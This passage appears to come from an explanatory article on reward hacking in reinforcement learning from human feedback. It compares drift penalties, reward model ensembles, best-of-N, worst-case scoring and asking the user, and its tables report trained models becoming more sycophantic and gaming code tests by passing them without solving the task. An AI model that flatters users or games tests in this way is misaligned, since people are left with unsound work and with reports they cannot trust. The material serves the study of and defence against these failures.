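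Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. At a given amount of drift, a policy trained with the penalty achieved no higher true reward than one trained without it, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns come from a test of whether the model sticks to a correct answer when a user disagrees. The others come from separate tuning runs for summaries and for code, where gaming means passing the tests without solving the task.

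| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |

The drift penalty removed 41% of the rise in sycophancy and 26% of the gain in helpfulness. The ensemble removed 53% of the rise in sycophancy and 36% of the gain in helpfulness. Both were worth having, but neither brought any of these problems close to its original level.

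A small N in best-of-N also limits drift, and N is easy to adjust for each user. A system could start with best-of-4 and increase N as labels arrive, although nobody seems to have tested such a schedule. Because the policy doesn't change, the system can drop a wrong guess immediately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* argues more generally that tuning a model to one fixed set of preferences makes it less useful for others, so it can be better to apply preferences after training when the objective may change.

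Worst-case scoring is the only one of these methods that directly uses the disagreement between hypotheses, but it can be too cautious. If the user does like agreement, with weights of (0, 2), reply A is worth 6 and the cautious choice, C, is worth only 2. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score in an ensemble generally worked less well than the alternatives. The simple average was usually the best or close to it, though cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. The models in their ensembles were all trained to predict the same reward, but when the hypotheses describe different kinds of user, an average can favour a reply that one kind loves and another finds useless.

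Stopping to ask can avoid both mistakes. Suppose the system treats the three hypotheses as equally likely, asks the user to compare A with C, updates the probabilities and then picks the reply with the highest average score. Allowing for slips in the user's answer, the average true value of the chosen reply is:

| Method | User is (2, 0) | User is (0, 2) | User is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on (1, 1) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
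| Worst-case scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask once, then use the average | 1.76 | 5.93 | 2.73 |

Asking does nearly as well as the better of the other two methods for each kind of user. It takes some of the user's time, so a system would have to save questions for cases where the hypotheses disagree about a high-scoring reply. *Targeting Misalignment* suggests another possible cue for when to ask: strong disagreement between the starting model and the reward model about a reply, on the grounds that neither may have enough information about it. Reply A would qualify, because the policy almost never writes it and the (1, 1) weights rank it first.

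Both cues fail when every hypothesis leaves out the same preference. If the user wants accuracy and no hypothesis includes it, the hypotheses still agree on C, which the policy writes 20% of the time, so neither cue prompts the system to ask. A small N or a strong drift penalty still helps a little, because it limits how far a wrong score can move the replies.
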